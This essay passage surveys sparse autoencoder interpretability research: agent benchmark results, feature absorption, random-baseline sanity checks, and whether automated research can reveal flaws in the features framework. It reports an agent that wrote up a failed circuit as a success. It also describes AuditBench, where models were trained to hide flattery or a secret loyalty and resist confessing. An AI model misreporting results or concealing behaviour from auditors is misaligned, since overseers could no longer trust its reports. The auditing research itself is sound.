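Barez and colleagues describe the standard procedure for checking the name a language model has given an SAE feature. A second model uses the name to predict how active the feature will be on new texts, and the score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the task in *SAEScientist-Bench*. (Yuqiao Tan, the first author, is not the Tan behind MechEvalAgent.) An agent receives a concept and has to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in an SAE for the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers. The concepts include languages, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms. The agent can write texts and ask which features are most active on them, or measure particular features on texts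 it chooses, before submitting one feature.

Each task has a reference feature that people selected with the help of Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The submitted feature gets three scores. The first depends on how prominent the feature is. On each of eight texts that express the concept, all 131,072 features are ranked by activity. If r is the submitted feature's average rank and r_ref is the reference feature's, then

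rank score = 100 × 2r_ref / (r + r_ref)

A feature as prominent as the reference scores 100. A feature that does not activate on a text gets the worst rank for that text, 131,072.

The second score measures whether the feature tells the concept apart from twelve control texts, some of them deliberately confusing, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control does:

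activation score = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

For the third score, the benchmark steers the model with the feature while the model answers 20 ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. If T is the average rating with the feature, T_base the average without it and T_random the average with a random direction of the same length, then

steering score = 100 × max(0, (T − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

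The overall score is the plain average of the three. Ten agents each did every task three times, and these are some of the results:

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
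| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |

The top three agents' scores are too close to rank, since repeated runs of one agent can differ by two points or more. All three came close to the reference in distinguishing the concept from the controls. In steering, the best agent scored 31.47, little more than half the reference's 57.75.

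Tan and colleagues treat this as a weakness in causal validation. But the agents could only measure activity and couldn't steer with a feature before submitting it, so they had to guess which of several promising features would change the model's output. A fairer test would let them steer with the candidates first.

### The search for Portuguese

The Portuguese task shows how differently the agents chose. These are the results from one run each:

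| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.08 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 13.9 |

Claude Opus 5 tested its candidate feature for Portuguese on a short passage about going to the bakery, written in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature's activation was 3.81 on the Portuguese, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. A feature for Portuguese should barely activate on English, so this result was a strong reason to drop the candidate, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. Steering with the feature did not change the model's language in any of the 20 answers.

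The feature was a bad choice, but its rank score of 0.08 makes it look worse than it was. The reference feature has an average rank of 13, so this score implies an average rank of around 32,500, about 2,500 times worse. Nearly all of this comes from two of the eight Portuguese texts, on which the chosen feature did not activate. Each counted as rank 131,072, and those two ranks alone bring the average to 32,768. On five of the other six texts, the chosen feature was more active than on any control text.

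GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 4.0 is misleading in a similar way. The feature it chose had an average rank of 643, in the top half a percent of the dictionary. The feature separated the Portuguese texts from the controls perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference. When asked to introduce itself in two sentences, the steered model began "Olá! Eu sou Gemma". When asked for a four-line poem about moonlight, it wrote four lines in Portuguese, whereas with the feature that Opus 4.8 chose, it wrote eleven lines and repeated itself. Neither the rank score nor the steering score reflects this difference.

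### Is the reference feature right?

Kimi K3 got 95 because it submitted the reference feature. Other agents' measurements gave them good reason to doubt that feature. Sol measured it at 20.96 and 26.81 on two Portuguese texts, but at 33.67 on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language. Opus 4.8 measured it at 10.02 on a Portuguese text and 45.58 on a French one about Brazil. The reference feature therefore fails the same standard as Opus 5's choice. It may respond to Portugal and Brazil as topics as well as to the language.

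The reference still scored perfectly on the benchmark's own texts, but those texts were not an independent test of it. The benchmark's creators had used them to check the reference features, whereas the agents never saw them.

The reference is also not always the best feature by the benchmark's own scores. In the task on property listings, the reference scored 39 for steering, while two features that agents submitted scored 90 and 94. Those two features made the model produce broken text in 32.5% and 52.5% of its outputs, respectively, but the steering score does not account for this. The gap of about 20 points between the best agent and the reference therefore measures both how often agents agreed with people's choices and how well they did the research.

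### Good counterexamples, poor readings

The agents did their best work when designing tests that could prove them wrong. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 had a candidate feature that activated at 32.92 on a text about a pet cat. It then tested the feature on phrases that contain the letters "cat" but have nothing to do with the animal. The feature activated at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on a text about a catalytic converter. Opus 5 submitted the reference feature, which activated at 1.27 and 0 on the same two texts.

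Tan and colleagues conclude that the rejected feature detects the letters c-a-t. Opus 5's tests support this, but Kimi K3's measurements do not. While looking for Portuguese in the same SAE, Kimi K3 measured the feature's activation on a passage about a trip to the market. The activation was 35.33 in English and 39.75 in Spanish, and neither version contains those letters, so the feature evidently responds to something broader. Opus 5 was still right to reject the feature, since that takes only one clear counterexample, but explaining what the feature does would take many more tests.

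GLM-5.2 designed equally good tests for a clinical-symptoms feature but misread one result. It discarded one candidate that responded to hospital administration as well as symptoms, another that responded to headaches but not a sore throat, and a third that was more active on a customer's complaint about a damaged product than on real symptoms. It also wrote a patient history that gave the patient's age, job, family and drinking habits but no symptoms. The feature it chose had an activation of 70.25 on that text, which GLM-5.2 treated as negligible in its report. When the benchmark steered Gemma with this feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma replied as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes. The feature was probably responding to the style of medical notes.

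More searching would not have fixed these mistakes. Opus 5 submitted the reference feature in 25 of its 60 investigations. In another 27, it measured the reference feature directly but chose a different one. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, given the faults in the references, but the choice of Portuguese feature was not. Kimi K3 wrote half as many test texts as Opus 5, measured fewer than half as many features, and did just as well overall.

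Agents also fail at reading the results when they use interpretability tools for a practical purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help agents judge claims about a model's behaviour. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B-IT, both with the tools and with only a transcript of the model's output. None of the tools helped any of the agents, and SAE readings made Gemini 3.1 Pro significantly worse. The fault could lie with the agents or with the readings, since researchers have also seriously criticised SAEs.

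An ordinary program could do part of the reading by rejecting any feature that is more active on a control text than on a text with the concept. This rule would have stopped Opus 5 from submitting its Portuguese feature, but it would also have rejected the reference feature, because of the English paragraph about Portuguese. Someone has to decide before applying the rule whether a text about Portuguese should count as an instance of the concept or as a control.

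## Whether automation has exposed flaws in the idea of features and circuits

An agent that searches for a Portuguese feature, or explains what each part of a circuit does, assumes that the feature or circuit exists. This assumption goes back to Olah and colleagues' 2020 "Circuits" programme, which, as Barez and colleagues describe it, treated networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. The strongest form of the idea is that a network divides into features that each mean one thing, joined in circuits that each do one job. If that is wrong, automated research could produce thousands of results with the same framework error.

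### What would count against the framework

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, name three properties that the right units would have. They would be unique, meaning that no other set would serve equally well; complete, meaning that they cover everything the network represents; and atomic, meaning that none can be broken into smaller meaningful parts. Evidence against any of these properties counts against the strong form of the framework. So does a feature that stays inactive when its concept is present, or a description of a network's behaviour that predicts that behaviour better without using features and circuits.

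When an experiment fails, it is often hard to tell whether the idea of features is wrong or the methods used to test it are. Most researchers look for features with SAEs, which can miss features that exist. The scores researchers use to judge SAEs can also be faulty.

How much a flaw matters also depends on the aim. Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses whatever helps with a safety problem, from "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of how a model works. In one pragmatic study, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated by steering along a direction, without fully explaining the mechanism. Steering can work even if the direction is not a true unit of the model's computation, but researchers who hope to rule out hidden dangers by listing everything in a network need the right units.

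### The letter S and the word "short"

Larger SAEs tend to find narrower features. A small SAE might have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm as long as the narrower features are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more troublesome version.

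Researchers looked for features that represent a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead, and its direction contained some of the S direction. This S component was about a fifth as large as the main S feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction.

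The team then removed features one at a time to see which ones the model needed to name the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When the team first took out that feature's S component, removing the rest of the feature had little effect. The "short" feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

SAE training rewards this arrangement. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, an SAE could represent the word with both features, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. It could also point the "short" feature halfway between the two directions and rebuild the same activations with that feature alone, at an activity of √2 (about 1.41). Training penalises total activity, so the second solution incurs a smaller penalty, provided the S feature stays off for that word. Chanin and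 colleagues tested this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. In absorption, a feature fails to fire on some inputs that fit its label because a more specific feature fires instead. A feature labelled "deception" with similar gaps could miss some deception without any sign of it.

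This is strong evidence that SAEs are poor at detecting features, but much weaker evidence against the idea of features. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, also uses a single direction, and it identified first letters better than any of the SAE features. The artificial data was built from true features that were separate directions, and the SAE still got them wrong.

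### Dictionaries that disagree

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, including eight trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then reconstructed the activations better. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had.

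Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE made unusually large errors on text containing that phrase. So the smaller SAE was incomplete, which is not very surprising. A defender of the framework could reply that researchers just need a bigger SAE.

A second experiment addresses that reply. If a network represents three shapes and three colours, six features can cover them, but each coloured shape needs two features at once. A larger SAE can instead learn nine features, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Training for sparsity favours the nine, although the six are more basic. To find out whether real SAEs do this, the team trained a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It used about four entries to rebuild each direction. It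 split a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E.

GPT-4o-mini had to pick the original feature from five options, using descriptions of its parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest may contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, and the network might still use "Einstein" as a unit. The experiment makes it hard to believe that a bigger dictionary is always closer to the basic units, but it doesn't rule out that such units exist. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether they do, and advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

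The features an SAE finds depend on its random starting point as well as its size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained in the same way from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. This is direct evidence against uniqueness, at least for the features that SAEs find.

### Scores that random features can match

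Researchers usually justify a dictionary by its scores, such as how well a language model's description of each feature predicts the feature's activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to untrained networks. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size, then trained SAEs on the randomized models.

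In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance in a control that fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. One plausible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it correctly.

The trained networks' features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while the random networks' features stayed tied to one or a few words. The standard score did not capture this difference, so a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features. The result leaves open whether trained networks have such features.

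*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the SAE instead of the network. In one version, the dictionary's directions started random and training could move them only a little. These partly random SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on picking out concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

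Although the directions could move "only a little", they still had plenty of room to learn. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction at that limit has a component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, and training is free to choose where that component points. This is large compared with the typical similarity between two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, which is about 0.02. SAEs with completely frozen directions did noticeably worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74, but they could still match ordinary SAEs at picking out concepts. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck, as in the earlier example of searching 10,000 features for honesty.

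Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The idea of features was again true by construction, yet the SAEs missed most of the features. The team describes its findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

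Chanin, the first author of the absorption paper, audited the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. One score measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Another score tended to get worse the longer an SAE trained. In a comparison of four similar SAEs, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven only measured how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. On several of the others, a different SAE came out best in each of three training runs. An agent that tried to improve SAEs by raising such a score would mostly be selecting for random variation between training runs.

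### Who found these flaws

People found all of them. Language models did some of the labelling and marking:

| Study | What the researchers did | What language models did |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Noticed the gap in the S feature and devised a measure of absorption | Served as the models under study |
| Leask and colleagues | Designed both comparisons of dictionaries | Described features and took the matching quiz |
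| Heap and colleagues | Chose the comparison with random networks | Described features and tested the descriptions |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Designed the partly random SAEs | Described features and tested the descriptions |
| Chanin | Designed the audit of the scores | Produced one of the scores under audit |

In the work on random networks and partly random SAEs, automated scoring contributed to the problem by giving high scores to features that should have scored poorly. People exposed this by choosing a comparison that the scoring did not include.

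None of these studies or the agent studies described earlier reports an AI agent finding a flaw in the framework itself. The closest case is the agent whose experiments cast doubt on a head's "previous-token" label, but this concerned only one component, and people ran the test that determined how doubtful the label was.

### Why automation might expose more of them

The hopeful argument has three premises:

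1. If the framework is wrong, some predictions that rest on it will fail.
2. Automation makes those predictions cheap to test in large numbers.
3. Agents will report the failures.

If all three hold, more automated research should expose framework errors sooner.

Chenhao Tan, whose group built MechEvalAgent, does not make this whole argument, but his case for interpretability as a "dream problem" supports much of it. He argues that agents can test many causal claims directly by experiment, and that the software for these experiments already exists. A stricter version of MechEvalAgent's generalizability check could also produce the kind of failed predictions that the first premise needs.

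### Why it might produce more of the same

The opposing argument is that running more agents would yield more results in terms of features and circuits, whether or not that framework is right. Existing toolkits for SAEs return features, and those for circuits return circuits. The papers in an agent's training data describe networks in these terms, and the scoring rules reward answers that use them.

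SAEScientist-Bench is a clear example, because Tan and colleagues require the agent to submit exactly one feature from a fixed dictionary. The agent cannot answer that the concept is spread over several features, or that the dictionary has no good feature for it. If an SAE had split Portuguese into one feature for formal writing and another for conversation, an agent that discovered this would still have to submit one of the two, and would lose marks on every Portuguese text where that feature was inactive. The gaps in the feature Claude Opus 5 chose for Portuguese could be due to absorption or to a bad choice, and the score does not distinguish between them.

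This design is reasonable for comparing how well agents search, and the benchmark is not meant to test the framework. But a high score cannot support the framework, because every possible answer assumes it.

The best reply is that human researchers learned from the same papers and used the same tools, yet still noticed faults in the framework. Chanin and colleagues found absorption while asking an ordinary question about ordinary SAEs. Leask and colleagues mention a better example, in which Engels and colleagues found a group of SAE features that together trace a cycle through the days of the week. Although SAEs return single directions, they helped to reveal a structure that single directions describe badly.

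But those researchers could publish the fault as their main result, an option the agent in the benchmark did not have. Scoring rules can change this. The public challenge to reproduce ICML papers, for instance, gave equal points for fully falsifying a claim and fully reproducing it. An interpretability benchmark could accept "no single feature" as an answer and include concepts for which that answer is correct. This would remove the pressure from scoring, but not the influence of the agent's training data.

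### When a flaw makes every prediction succeed

Absorption fits the premise that flaws cause predictions to fail. The label "starts with S" predicts that the feature will be active on "short", but it is inactive. Automation is well suited to finding more cases of a known flaw, and once people had described absorption, a program could look for it elsewhere. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies the 2024 method to a new SAE design, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

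The result on random networks is an exception. The descriptions predicted the features' activity well, which was a problem because these networks had learned nothing. An agent that ran ten times as many of these tests on trained networks would have recorded ten times as many successes and missed the problem, because finding it required someone to ask whether the test could fail at all.

A supporter of automation can answer that asking this question can become routine. Heap and colleagues recommend comparisons with random networks as standard practice, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random SAEs as a reusable check. Each SAE takes about 12 hours to train on a single processor, so an agent could easily run such checks on every new design. The checks would catch this flaw if it recurred, but they would not necessarily reveal a new kind of flaw.

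A failed prediction seldom shows what went wrong. Chanin and colleagues could blame the SAE with some confidence because they had also built artificial data whose true features they knew. In a real network, the same failure might come from a fault in the label, the SAE or the framework. An agent that can always blame the label and try another has little reason to question the SAE or the framework.

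### Cheap tests and tools that did not help

There is good evidence that automation makes predictions cheap to test. *Would this change your answer?* describes a system in which an agent notices something odd in a model's answers and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 had the error, which showed that the names had misled the model. An investigation like this takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars.

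These experiments provided the correct answers for the test mentioned earlier, in which none of three interpretability tools helped agents predict whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. A change counted as real if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no gain.

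This is the closest practical example of the hopeful argument, since automation supplied thousands of tests and the result surprised the researchers. But people chose the question, and the problem is not specific to features, because only one of the three tools was an SAE. The other two describe activations in ordinary language without dividing them into a fixed list of features, and they did no better.

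The tools' outputs suggest a more general problem. They nearly always mentioned both the concept in the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question, but seldom described how the two were related. For one of the language-based tools, a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. An agent cannot work out what would happen without a concept just from knowing that it is present. The result applies only to tools that read activations. The test excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that could intervene could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

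Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did allow steering. They trained 56 versions of language models, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. The best tool raised success to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target.

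Some tools that look inside the model helped on some targets. The five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. A supporter of interpretability could fairly conclude that the tools are useful in the right conditions. However, these hidden behaviours are artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* warns that success on them may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

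The problem may also lie with the agents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or found the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. A stronger agent might do better, although Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from such tools in the prediction test. The two studies show no clear gain for auditing agents from current SAEs, but they do not settle whether the problem lies with the agents, the SAEs or the idea of features.

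### Whether agents report the failures

Agents have a mixed record of reporting failures. One wrote up the circuit that retained −4.2% of performance as a success, although the failed prediction was clearly visible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected its own explanation of an arithmetic component after a negative result and found a better one. Both agents were trying to identify the correct circuit or role, and neither had reason to ask whether circuits were the right kind of explanation.

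Another program can correct some of this by comparing an agent's conclusion with its output, as MechEvalAgent did for the −4.2% circuit. A failure that the agent explains away with a new label is harder to detect, because each new label may be reasonable on its own. The failures suggest that the framework is wrong only when someone examines many of them together and finds that no label works for long.

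A direct test would use networks or artificial activations in which the framework is known to fail. Some concepts could be single directions, others could lie on a ring, and others could have no separate representation. Agents would get the usual tools and an open question about how the network represents each concept. Their recall for framework errors would be the share of rings they reported as rings, and their false alarm rate would be the share of single directions they called something else.
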